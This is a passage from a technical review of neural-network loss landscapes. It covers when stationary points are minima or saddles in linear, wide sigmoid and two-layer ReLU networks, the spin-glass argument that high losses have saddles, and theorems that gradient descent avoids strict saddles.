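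Suppose the entries are 3, 2 and 1. The stationary points have eight possible losses: 0, 0.5, 2, 2.5, 4.5, 5, 6.5 and 7. Only the points with loss 0 are minima. A saddle can be non-strict only if the learned entries are the largest ones, which means none of them (loss 7), 3 alone (loss 2.5), or 3 and 2 (loss 0.5). Achour and colleagues warn that one could mistake a plateau at one of these losses for a global minimum.

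Even at these losses, some of the saddles are strict. When r entries are present and no matrix has rank below r, a saddle is non-strict if at least three matrices have rank exactly r. All three matrices have rank 0 at the origin of the three-weight loss, but only two do elsewhere on the axes. A network with two matrices cannot meet this condition, which fits Kawaguchi's result that all its saddles are strict.

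These results depend on the squared error. For other differentiable convex losses, Wendin and Altafini report that there are no suboptimal local minima if the hidden layers are at least as wide as either the input or the output, but that narrower layers can introduce them.

Kawaguchi extended the theorem to deep ReLU networks by assuming that each path from input to output is active at random, with the same probability and independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over this randomness makes the network linear. The assumption comes from work that modelled network losses as spin glasses, and Kawaguchi acknowledges that it is unrealistic. In a real ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which paths are active.

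### A layer wider than the training set

Nguyen and Hein (2017) kept the nonlinear units and assumed instead that one of the hidden layers has more units than there are training examples. Their result, as summarised in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2021), covers deep networks with sigmoi​d or similar units. For almost every setting of the weights, if that setting is a local minimum, it is a global one.

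The reason is easiest to see when the wide layer is the last hidden layer, the network has one output and the loss is squared error. Let F be the matrix of that layer's outputs, with one row for each of the n examples. F is the part of J (the matrix of derivatives discussed earlier) that corresponds to the output weights, so J has rank n wherever F does. Every stationary point where F has rank n is therefore a global minimum with zero loss.

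This argument covers all stationary points, not just local minima, so wherever F has rank n, a zero gradient implies a minimum. One can also compute the rank at the final weights of a real network. However, the argument requires a very wide layer, with at least 50,000 units for a training set of 50,000 images.

Sigmoid networks have analytic losses, meaning that a power series represents the loss near every point, and the stationary points of a non-constant analytic function have zero volume. A statement about "almost every" setting of the weights could therefore be true even if every local minimum were suboptimal. The result is informative because of the conditions that define the exceptions, such as F having too low a rank. Nguyen and Hein conjectured that even the exceptions include no suboptimal local minima, but Petzka and Sminchisescu later constructed some.

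### Two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay

Clarke stationarity replaces the zero-gradient condition at the kinks in a ReLU network's loss. It requires only that some weighted average of the nearby gradients is zero, so a Clarke stationary point need not be a minimum.

Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *All Local Minima are Global for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer, weight decay and any convex loss on the outputs. They relate the training problem to a convex one. If the set of training examples that activate a hidden unit is fixed, the unit's contribution to the network's output depends linearly on v = αu, where u is the unit's vector of incoming weights and α is its outgoing weight. The unit's weight-decay penalty, (β/2)(‖u‖² + α²), is at least β‖v‖, with equality when ‖u‖ = |α|. They prove that ‖u‖ = |α| for every unit at a Clarke stationary point.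 With one vector v for each possible set of active examples and each sign of α, the penalised loss becomes convex.

Let m* be the smallest number of non-zero vectors in any solution of the convex problem; m* is at most n + 1. Lacotte and Pilanci prove that if the network has at least n + 1 + m* hidden units, then from any setting of the weights there is a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. For n = 50,000 examples, the theorem could require as many as 100,002 units.

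#### Why such a path does not rule out suboptimal minima

The paper's title is a stronger claim than this theorem. For example, if the inputs 1 and −1 both have the target 1, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors plus weight decay with β = 0.1, then n and m* are both 2 and the theorem applies to networks with at least five hidden units. If each of the m hidden units has incoming and outgoing weights of √(0.9/m), the network outputs 0.9 for the input 1 and 0 for −1, and its penalised loss is 0.595.

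This is a local minimum. Small changes leave all the incoming weights positive, so the output for −1 stays at 0. If s is the output for the input 1, the penalty is at least 0.1s, so the loss is at least ½(s − 1)² + ½ + 0.1s, which is never below 0.595. But a network with one positive and one negative incoming weight can produce nonzero outputs for both inputs and reach a loss of 0.19. The suboptimal minimum exists at every width.

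Along the first part of the theorem's path, the loss stays constant while one unit's weights shrink to zero and the others grow to compensate. That unit's incoming weight then becomes negative, the unit begins to fit the input −1, and the loss falls. Gradient descent would not follow the first part of the path, because the gradient is zero all along it.

*The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020), a retitled revision of the paper, claims that all strict local minima are global, where "strict" means lower than every other point nearby. This is correct but says very little about trained networks, because at the required width the only possible strict local minimum is the network whose weights are all zero. A strict local minimum of that width would have to include idle units, since otherwise a path of constant loss leads away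 from it. But an idle unit can take over part of any active unit's contribution to the output without changing the loss, so a network with any active units cannot be a strict minimum.

Wang and colleagues also show that each stationary point corresponds to a global minimum of a smaller convex problem, which includes only the activation patterns of the network's existing units. In the example, the smaller problem omits units that respond to −1. The all-zero network is also stationary. It solves the problem in which no unit is active, but it is a saddle of the actual loss. A stationary point can therefore be optimal for the smaller problem without being even a local minimum of the actual loss.

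The convex problem does provide a test for global minima. A stationary point is a global minimum if no small new unit, whatever its activation pattern, could reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty. In the example, a unit that responds to −1 with weights of size t reduces the error term by about t² and adds only 0.1t² to the penalty, so the test correctly rejects the point. The test takes polynomial time in the numbers of examples and units, but the number of patterns to check can grow exponentially with the input dimension.

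### Minima that trap gradient descent

The minima in the example above require a special choice of weights. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found suboptimal minima by running ordinary gradient descent from random starting points. They used the student and teacher networks described earlier. The student had n units and the teacher had k, and the teacher's weight vectors were orthogonal and of length 1. The loss was half the expected squared error, and a student with n ≥ k could reach zero loss.

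Safran and Shamir did 1,000 runs for each combination of sizes up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended near a suboptimal local minimum.

| Teacher units, k | n = k | n = k + 1 | n = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

When the student and teacher had equal numbers of units, no run was trapped for k below 6, but the share of trapped runs rose from 0.3% at k = 6 to 94% at k = 20. With two or more extra student units, no run was trapped at any size tested. Safran and Shamir caution that larger networks may still have such minima, and there is some reason to expect them because the share also rose with k when the student had one extra unit.

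The runs stopped once the gradient for each unit had a length of at most 10⁻⁹. To prove that a minimum was nearby, Safran and Shamir computed the length ε of the whole gradient, a lower bound λ > 0 on the Hessian's eigenvalues, and an upper bound B on the third derivatives around the end point. At a distance t from the end point, the loss is then higher than at the end point by at least

−εt + ½λt² − Bt³/6.

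If this is positive at some distance r, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre. The lowest point in the ball must then lie inside the sphere, so it is a local minimum. In the verified runs, r was always below 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the loss was too high for the minimum to be global. Safran and Shamir did the arithmetic with guaranteed precision, so the result is a computer-assisted proof.

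The method infers from a small gradient that a minimum is nearby, without assuming anything about the rest of the loss. It requires every eigenvalue to be positive, which is possible here because the fixed outgoing weights leave no rescaling symmetry. Safran and Shamir failed to verify only a few candidate points, at most 2.4% of the runs at any size. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can end next to a local minimum, as well as a counterexample to the claim that all local minima are global.

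The trapped student networks had still learned most of the task. With k = 20, the average loss at the minima was 0.033, compared with about 3.4 for the best constant output. In the minimum found at k = 6, five of the student's units nearly match five of the teacher's, and the sixth points largely away from the remaining teacher unit.

Safran and Shamir prove that a teacher with random Gaussian weights also produces such minima, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the input dimension grows. By contrast, Luo, Wu and Lee (2018) prove in *No spurious local minima in a two hidden unit Relu network* that every local minimum is global in the two-unit network they studied. A theorem about a very small network may therefore fail for a slightly larger one.

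### Copying a unit

Every stationary point of a two-layer network gives rise to stationary points of wider networks. We can replace a hidden unit that has incoming weights w and outgoing weight v with two units that both have incoming weights w and have outgoing weights λv and (1 − λ)v. The network's output is the same for every λ, so the loss is constant along a line in the larger weight space.

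If the original point was stationary, so is every point on this line. The slope with respect to each copy's outgoing weight equals the original unit's, and the slope with respect to each copy's incoming weights is λ or 1 − λ times the original unit's, so all these slopes are zero. More copies produce a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set.

To see whether these points are minima, move the two copies apart by changing their incoming weights to w + (1 − λ)td and w − λtd, where d is any direction and t is small. The first-order effects on the output cancel. If the units are smooth and the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the loss changes by approximately

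½λ(1 − λ)t² dᵀMd, where M = v Σₖ rₖσ″(w · xₖ)xₖxₖᵀ.

Here σ″ is the second derivative of the unit's response and rₖ is the output minus the right answer on example k. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* names M the "inner Hessian". Fukumizu and Amari had shown in 2000 when copying produces a minimum. The newer paper also identifies the saddles. If the original point is a local minimum with non-zero loss, the outcome depends on M and λ:

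| Eigenvalues of M | Local minima | Saddles |
|---|---|---|
| all positive | 0 < λ < 1 | all other λ |
| all negative | λ < 0 or λ > 1 | 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 |
| some positive, some negative | none | every λ |

With more than two copies, a positive M gives a minimum if every copy's share of the outgoing weight is positive. A negative M gives one if exactly one share is positive and the rest are negative. If the original point is a saddle, every point that copying produces is also a saddle. If the original loss is zero, copying produces only global minima.

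#### A worked example

A network with one unit outputs v·e^(wx) and is trained on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. If the targets are 0, 3 and 0, the weights v = 1 and w = 0 give an isolated local minimum. The network outputs 1 for every input, the loss is 3, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and 4. If the targets are 3, 0 and 3, the weights v = 2 and w = 0 give a local minimum with the same loss and eigenvalues.

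Splitting the unit into two copies that share its outgoing weight equally puts the network at a minimum for the answers 0, 3, 0, where M = 2, and at a saddle for 3, 0, 3, where M = −4. Moving the copies' incoming weights to s and −s changes their combined output to v(e^(sx) + e^(−sx))/2, which is higher at −1 and 1 than at 0. This makes the fit worse for the first data set and better for the second.

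For the answers 0, 3, 0, the two-unit network has local minima at loss 3 when λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 and λ = 1 it has non-strict saddles, because the factor λ(1 − λ) is zero. When λ is below 0 or above 1, the saddles are strict. For instance, at λ = 2 the outgoing weights are 2 and −1. Moving the incoming weights to −t and −2t changes the output to 1 − (1 − e^(−tx))², which is still 1 at 0 but less than 1 at −1 and 1, so the loss falls.

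#### Suboptimal minima at any width

Repeatedly copying a unit extends a suboptimal minimum to networks of any width. In the example with answers 0, 3, 0, any number of copies with positive shares gives a local minimum with loss 3, even though three units with different incoming weights can fit the data exactly. Identical copies have identical outputs, so F has rank 1 and these minima are among the exceptions in Nguyen and Hein's theorem.

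Petzka and Sminchisescu used this method to refute Nguyen and Hein's conjecture for sigmoid networks. They generated data with a larger network, trained a network with one unit per hidden layer on it, and found a local minimum with non-zero loss. They then copied its units as many times as they liked. In networks with more than one hidden layer, a further condition must hold for copying to preserve the minimum. This condition always holds in the last hidden layer but rarely in earlier ones, where copying more often produces saddles.

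The minima they constructed belong to what they call a non-attracting region. Weights can move through this region at constant loss and then descend from its edge, as in the example when λ increases past 1. Petzka and Sminchisescu prove that every suboptimal local minimum lies in such a region if one hidden layer has more units than there are training examples and no later layer is wider than the one before it. Gradient descent could still stop there, but they expect the noise in stochastic gradient descent to move the weights out eventually. They also consider it vanishingly unlikely that training from a proper random start would reach their most degenerate minima.

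Theorists had previously confused non-attracting regions with an absence of local minima. Poston and colleagues (1991) reported that sigmoid networks with one very wide hidden layer have no suboptimal local minima. In 1999, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers objected that the proof used an unconventional definition of a local minimum and did not rule out minima in the usual sense.

Petzka and Sminchisescu also found suboptimal minima "at infinity", where the loss approaches a limit from above as some weights grow without bound. These exist for almost every finite data set if the loss is squared error and the network has sigmoid units, with at least two in each hidden layer. They are suboptimal unless the network can do no better than a constant output. A training run that heads towards one never reaches a stationary point.

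### Realistic assumptions against strong conclusions

The theorems with the most complete conclusions concern the networks least like those in use.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik | linear network, two matrices, narrow hidden layer | every local minimum is global |
| Kawaguchi | linear network, any depth and widths | every local minimum is global; all other stationary points are saddles, some of them non-strict from three matrices |
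| Nguyen and Hein | sigmoid-like units, one layer wider than the training set | local minima are global outside an exceptional set |
| Lacotte and Pilanci | two-layer ReLU network, weight decay, at least n + 1 + m* units | from any weights, a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises |
| Safran and Shamir | two-layer ReLU network, Gaussian inputs, student and teacher both with 6 to 20 units | suboptimal local minima exist |
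| Petzka and Sminchisescu | deep sigmoid network of any width, constructed data | suboptimal local minima exist |

Only linear networks have a complete classification, and they cannot learn anything that a single matrix cannot. The theorems for nonlinear networks require a layer with about as many units as there are training examples, which is impractical when there are millions of examples. Even then, they either exclude some weights or prove only that a path exists. With fewer units, whether suboptimal minima exist can depend on small details. Safran and Shamir's experiments no longer found suboptimal minima after two units were added to the student network.

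Another approach is to bound the loss at the end point rather than classify the point. Kim and Pilanci do this in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, for two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay and random training data. They show that the relative gap between the lowest penalised loss and that of a simpler convex problem is at most of order √(log n). Under further assumptions, they also show that local gradient methods reach a low training loss with high probability. Such a result can justify calling a trained network nearly optimal, whether its final weights are at a minimum, a saddle or no stationary point.

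## The argument that high-dimensional losses have saddles instead of poor minima

Another argument for trusting the end point of training relies on probability instead of theorems about particular networks. A network has so many weights that, at a stationary point where the loss is high, some direction almost certainly leads down. The full argument has three premises:

1. In a random function of many variables, nearly all high stationary points are saddles.
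2. Network losses resemble such functions.
3. Training does not stop at saddles.

If all three premises hold, training can stop only where the loss is low. The first two imply that most stationary points are saddles, so inferring that a stationary point is a minimum requires premise 3 or the value of the loss.

### Coin flips

Suppose that each of the n eigenvalues of the Hessian at a stationary point is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. They are all positive with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for n = 10 and 8 × 10⁻³¹ for n = 100. On this estimate, almost every stationary point is a saddle.

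Minima can be a tiny share of the stationary points and still be numerous and poor. The earlier example 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² has minima of −5 and −32, with a peak between them. Adding 100 copies of it, each with its own variable, gives a function with 3¹⁰⁰ stationary points. About 10³⁰ of these (2¹⁰⁰) are minima, although they make up a fraction of only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. A typical minimum has about half its variables in each valley and a value of about −1,850, far above the global minimum of −3,200. Gradient descent moves each variable separately, so if each variable is equally likely to start on either side of the peak, a run with small steps will almost always end at a poor minimum.

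### Random landscapes

The eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to keep apart, so they are not independent. In a large symmetric N × N matrix of independent Gaussian entries, the probability that all are positive is of order e^(−cN²) for some constant c, which is far smaller than the coin-flip estimate. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, explain why this probability does not apply to Gaussian fields, which are random functions whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The Hessian of such a field is a random matrix plus a random multiple of the identity matrix, which can raise all the eigenvalues together. Their formulas imply that minima make up roughly e^(−N) of the stationary points, so the fraction falls exponentially with N, as in the coin-flip estimate, even though the eigenvalues are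 not independent.

The main result concerns height. At a typical stationary point, the eigenvalues follow a semicircular distribution of fixed width, and its centre moves up as the value of the field goes down. Let h be the depth of the stationary point below the field's average, in units that make h = 1 the depth at which the whole semicircle becomes positive. The share of negative eigenvalues is then

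(arccos h − h√(1 − h²))/π.

| Depth h | Negative eigenvalues at a typical stationary point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 2% |
| 1 | none |

With a million variables, a typical stationary point at h = 0.9 still has about 19,000 directions of negative curvature. Above h = 1, typical stationary points are minima.

This is much better than the coin-flip argument because it links the type of a stationary point to its height. However, it does not show that minima are nearly as low as the global minimum. Bray and Dean find that most minima lie at or above the threshold h = 1, where saddles outnumber them. The height of these typical minima does not depend on the size of the region considered, but the global minimum gets lower as the region grows. Azaïs and Delmas (*Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, 2025) prove that stationary points form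 layers, sorted by height and number of negative eigenvalues, only if the region's volume grows with the dimension at a suitable rate.

### Dauphin and colleagues' measurements

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues brought this argument to deep learning in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). They took Bray and Dean's result to mean that all local minima are likely to have an error close to the global minimum's, and tested whether network losses show the same relation between height and curvature.

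They used Newton's method to find stationary points of every kind. Each step jumps to the stationary point of a local quadratic approximation. For x² − y², a Newton step from (1, 1) lands on the saddle at the origin, while gradient descent moves away from it in the y direction. Newton's method is therefore well suited to looking for saddles, though this makes it a poor way to minimise a loss.

Dauphin and colleagues used small networks and shrank images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10 × 10 pixels. For MNIST, they ran 200 searches, half from random weights and half from weights taken at various stages of 20 training runs, with a little noise added. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for 10 to 300 passes through the data and searched from weights saved along the way.

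They plotted the error at each point they found against its share of negative eigenvalues, and the points lay close to a rising curve, as the theory predicts. The eigenvalues did not follow a semicircle, and many were close to zero, but the distribution shifted towards negative values as the error rose.

They also designed an optimiser that divides the gradient by the absolute value of each eigenvalue, so that it moves away from saddles. On a network with seven hidden layers, stochastic gradient descent had stalled at an error of 1.0, and continuing with the new optimiser reduced the error to 0.57. Training had evidently not stalled at a good minimum, and perhaps not at a minimum at all. Dauphin and colleagues warn that the plateaus around saddles can look like local minima.

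### Networks as spin glasses

Dauphin and colleagues gave no theoretical reason for network losses to resemble random fields. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, supplied one by adding assumptions until the loss became the energy of a spin glass, a physical model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the weights along it, provided that every unit on the path is active. Choromanska and colleagues assume that:

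- each path has its own Gaussian input, independent of all the others
- every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs
- a small set of distinct weights can do the work of the whole network, with every product of these weights appearing about equally often
- the sum of the squared weights is fixed.

A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output has 7,550 weights and 250,000 paths. The model replaces the 100 inputs with 250,000 independent ones, and the 7,550 weights with 63, the cube root of the number of paths.

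After these replacements, the loss is a random polynomial on a sphere, and mathematicians had already counted the stationary points of such polynomials. With three layers of weights, their formulas give a global minimum near −1.657Λ and a threshold at −1.633Λ, where Λ is the number of distinct weights. For large Λ, almost all stationary points with few directions of negative curvature lie between these two levels, so nearly every local minimum is within 1.5% of the lowest value. Above the threshold, nearly all stationary points are saddles with many directions of negative curvature. For Λ = 1,000, the leading terms give about 10¹⁵⁰ stationary points but only about half a million minima.

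This model supports "poor minima are rare" more strongly than Bray and Dean's does. It also supports a limited form of "stationary points are minima", because minima vastly outnumber saddles well below the threshold. But at the threshold itself, the formulas give the same exponential growth rate for minima and for saddles with any fixed number of negative eigenvalues. Choromanska and colleagues found that gradient descent gets trapped at roughly that level in simulated spin glasses. Training in the model therefore stops near the level where we can least infer from a zero gradient whether a point is a minimum or a saddle.

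Choromanska and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks at each of several widths on shrunken MNIST images. The losses on test images varied less from run to run as the networks got wider, as they would if poor minima became rarer. At the end of training, the Hessians had either no negative eigenvalues or around 1%. In a network with a few thousand weights, 1% is still dozens of directions of negative curvature. The end points with negative eigenvalues were not minima, and the loss was not quasi-convex near them. They had also set all eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in size to zero, so even the points they counted as minima may not have passed the second-order test.

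### The assumptions that fail

Some of the assumptions are false by construction, because in a real network the same input feeds many paths and paths are not active at random. The spin-glass formula also leaves out the correct answers, so the model describes a loss with nothing to learn. In *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether theorists could drop some of them. Kawaguchi gave a partial answer, but kept the assumption that paths are active independently of the inputs.

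*The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption. If it were true, every ReLU unit in a network would be active on about the same share of the examples. The shares were roughly equal in a fully connected network with random weights and random inputs, but they varied widely between units in networks trained to at least 97% accuracy on MNIST. The assumption is therefore less accurate for trained networks, which are the networks the argument is meant to explain.

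Baskerville and colleagues also extended the spin-glass calculation to other kinds of unit and found that the number of stationary points grows exponentially at the same rate for all of them. The result therefore does not depend on ReLU in particular, but its insensitivity to the kind of unit is also a weakness, since the choice of unit can make a large difference to training in practice.

Real networks also differ from the model in their curvature, with a few very large Hessian eigenvalues and many near zero instead of a semicircular distribution. The stationary points of a generic Gaussian random function are isolated, and the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues at them. The model therefore leaves out the curves of minima that rescaling creates and the non-strict saddles of deep linear networks, which are two of the main reasons it is hard to tell whether a network is at a minimum.

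### Searches that stop at gradient-flat points

The measurements might still support the argument even if the spin-glass derivation does not. Frye and colleagues dispute them on the ground that many of the points in the old plots may not have been stationary. Newton's method looks for a step p that solves

∇L + Hp = 0.

If the gradient is not zero but H∇L = 0, no step solves this equation. The standard compromise is to take the shortest step that minimizes the error in the equation. Here that step is p = 0, so the search stops even though the loss still slopes. Frye and colleagues call any point with H∇L = 0 gradient-flat, because the gradient does not change, to first order, along its own direction. Gradient-flat points include all stationary points, as well as some points where the gradient is not zero.

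Searches that minimise the squared length of the gradient have the same weakness, as *Saddlepoints in Unsupervised Least Squares* (2021) also notes. The gradient of ½‖∇L‖² is H∇L, where H is the Hessian of L, so such a search can settle at a local minimum of the gradient's length where the gradient is not zero. Frye and colleagues report that critics in chemical physics had already pointed this out twice.

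#### A two-variable example

Frye and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

The slope of f in the x direction is x³ − 6x + 9 = (x + 3)(x² − 3x + 3), which is zero only at x = −3. The only stationary point is therefore the global minimum at (−3, 0), where f is 6.25. The curvature in the x direction, 3x² − 6, is zero at x = √2. At (√2, 0), the gradient is about (3.34, 0) and the Hessian H has eigenvalues 0 and 10. The gradient points along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, so H∇f = 0.

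Some of their searches converged towards this point. The squared length of the gradient levelled off at about 11, which is so far below its starting value, by several orders of magnitude, that it can look like zero on an ordinary graph. But f is 47.7 at this point and keeps falling as x decreases.

An index computed at such a point can also be misleading. This function has no saddles, but its curvature in the x direction is negative just to the left of √2. A search that stopped there would seem to have found a saddle high above the minimum, with half its eigenvalues negative, which is the pattern Dauphin and colleagues were looking for.

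#### Linear and non-linear networks

For linear networks, theory gives the stationary points exactly, so Frye and colleagues could use them to test Newton-MR, a version of Newton's method suited to Hessians with zero eigenvalues. Runs that brought the squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰ recovered the correct relation between loss and negative curvature. When they stopped runs at 10⁻², the relation was far from correct.

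On a non-linear network with the same data, no run showed the sudden acceleration that marks convergence to a stationary point. Frye and colleagues then ran 100 searches on a small network that learned to reproduce MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels:

| Where the search ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| probably at a stationary point (squared gradient below 10⁻¹⁰) | 14% |
| in a gradient-flat region, with a larger gradient | 28% |
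| neither | 58% |

One run ended in a gradient-flat region with a squared gradient of 0.00002, smaller than any value the researchers had seen while training the network. So even a gradient that is very small for training may not mean that a stationary point is nearby.

When Frye and colleagues plotted the flattest point from each run, they saw a rising curve like the one in the earlier work, but most of the points were not stationary. The few points that were probably stationary did not follow the curve. They had the same loss as a network with all its weights at zero, and a small but non-zero share of their eigenvalues were negative. Rowan (2025), in *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method*, likewise found that exact Newton steps reliably took small regression networks to a trivial solution that outputs zero everywhere. The Hessian showed that this solution was a saddle.

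In another experiment by Frye and colleagues, a network with weight decay learned random labels for 50 images, and one search found a poor local minimum with a loss of ln 2. A network that gives both classes equal probability has this loss, so the point was probably the all-zero network. With three layers of weights and no biases, small weights change the output only to third order in their size, while weight decay raises the loss to second order, so the all-zero network is a local minimum however many weights it has.

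#### The old plots

Dauphin and colleagues do not report how small the gradient was at the points they plotted. Frye and colleagues note that Dauphin's saddle-avoiding optimiser seems to have stopped at a gradient of length about 1, only ten times smaller than during training. If the searches ended with gradients of similar size, the published curve probably describes gradient-flat points. This is an inference, because Frye and colleagues lacked the detail to repeat the original search exactly and their own networks were tiny. Even so, the curve cannot count as a confirmed measurement of stationary points.

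Even with better convergence, the searches would not sample stationary points at random, because each search finds only points that attract it from its starting point. Bray and Dean raised a similar concern about simulations of glass, where the way researchers prepare the system before the search may bias the results. Half of the MNIST searches and all of the CIFAR-10 searches started from weights reached during training, so they could provide little evidence about the rest of the landscape.

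### What survives

In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) describe the assumptions behind the spin-glass argument as "unverified for practical architectures". They still accept the broad link between loss and curvature, in which the Hessian has many negative eigenvalues where the error is high, and most of its eigenvalues are near zero or positive where the error is low. This link does not require the points to be stationary, so it can hold even if Frye and colleagues are right about the old plots. Huang and Deng also describe the minima of over-parameterised networks as large connected sets, rather than the isolated points of a spin glass.

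The claim that poor minima are rare remains plausible for large networks if it means that training seldom finds them. Theorists have constructed poor minima for networks of any width, and successful training does not show that a loss has none. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, studied a model with one layer of weights that has to recover a hidden vector from measurements that do not reveal their signs. Unlike the spin-glass model, theirs keeps the data and the correct answers in the loss. In simulations with 512 weights, the minima that trapped gradient descent had losses in the range their theory predicted. With more data, gradient descent began to succeed at about the point where the theory predicted that typical minima would turn into saddles, with a downward direction towards the answer. Their count of minima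 still allowed for many other poor ones at that point.

Algorithms can also fail to find minima even when there are many of them. In *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, Huang and Sellke (2025) consider a spin glass with exponentially many stable optima and prove that a broad class of algorithms, those that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, fails to find them. So even if a network's loss were exactly like that of a spin glass, training would not necessarily end at a minimum with upward curvature in every direction.

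None of this supports inferring a minimum from a zero gradient. If the random-landscape argument is right, most stationary points have negative curvature in some direction, and the loss is not quasi-convex near any of them. *Flatland* (2026) also provides some direct evidence that training can reach such points, reporting that some runs of gradient descent with large steps encountered stationary points whose Hessians had both positive and negative eigenvalues. The argument favours a minimum only when the loss is well below the threshold, and the spin-glass formulas give that threshold for the model, not for a real network.

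## Whether training reaches a stationary point and avoids saddles

If most stationary points are saddles, whether training ends at a minimum depends on the training method. Theorists have proved that gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle. To conclude that training ends at a minimum, one must also show that it converges to a stationary point, and measurements on large networks cast doubt on that.

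### How gradient descent leaves strict saddles

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. For example, on the function x² − y² with step size η = ¼, each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. A run that starts at (1, 0.000001) first heads almost straight for the saddle at the origin, and after 13 steps the length of the gradient has fallen from 2 to less than 0.0005. By then y has grown to about 0.0002, and after 35 steps it is above 1. A run converges to the saddle only if y starts at exactly zero, which almost never happens with a random start.

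For a general loss, the points close to a strict saddle from which a run stays nearby and converges all lie on a surface, possibly curved, with fewer dimensions than the weight space, so the surface has zero volume. A run could also start elsewhere and land on the surface later, so Lee and colleagues trace the surface backwards. If the learning rate is small enough, the map from w to w − η∇L(w) has a smooth inverse, so the set of points that reach the surface after any given number of steps also has zero volume. The union of these sets over all numbers of steps has zero volume too.

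### What the theorem assumes

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The loss is twice continuously differentiable.
- The gradient changes at a rate of at most β, and the learning rate is fixed and below 1/β.
- The starting point is random, with zero probability of falling in any given set of zero volume.

We can conclude that a run ends at a minimum only if we also assume that every saddle is strict and that the run converges to some point. Lee and colleagues remark that the theorem is trivially true of a run that has no limit.

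ReLU networks do not meet the first assumption. Even the smooth two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² does not meet the second, because its curvature grows without bound as the weights grow. Lee and colleagues could rule out convergence to the whole set of saddles only if the set was countable, but the saddles of the three-weight loss, for example, fill whole lines. Panageas and Piliouras (2016) removed that restriction in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*. In *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, Musat and Boumal (2025) proved, without needing β, that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for any twice continuously differentiable loss with almost every fixed learning rate.

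The word "almost" is necessary. Suppose a loss has a strict saddle at s and equals ½‖w − s‖² in some region away from s. With step size η = 1, a single step takes every point in that region to s. With any other η, a step maps the region to a scaled copy of itself, which still has volume, so almost all of it misses the points that lead to the saddle.

Musat and Boumal also cite proofs that stochastic gradient descent avoids strict saddles. Lee and colleagues caution that the results available in 2016 required noise with enough variance in every direction, which minibatches often do not provide.

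#### When a run must converge

Lee and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which gradient descent converges. One set requires isolated stationary points and bounded sublevel sets. Lee and colleagues expect most machine-learning losses to have bounded sublevel sets, but network losses without weight decay generally do not. For example, the two-weight loss is zero along a hyperbola, which is unbounded.

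The other set requires the run to stay in a bounded region and the loss to satisfy the Łojasiewicz inequality near each stationary point p:

‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ m|L(w) − L(p)|ᵃ, for some m > 0 and some a between 0 and 1, with 1 excluded.

The PL condition is the special case of the Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent a = ½. Every analytic loss satisfies the general inequality, including those of sigmoid networks. Weight decay keeps the weights in a bounded region, and the inequality then makes the total length of their path finite. For a sigmoid network with weight decay, full-batch gradient descent with a small enough fixed learning rate therefore converges to a stationary point.

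For deep linear networks, *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) proves that gradient descent converges without weight decay. For almost every starting point that the theorem covers, the limit is not a strict saddle, so the product of the weight matrices is the best matrix of its rank. But the limit may still be a non-strict saddle. In the earlier example with entries 3, 2 and 1, the limit can have a loss of 7, 2.5, 0.5 or 0, and it is a minimum only if the loss is 0.

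### How long escape can take

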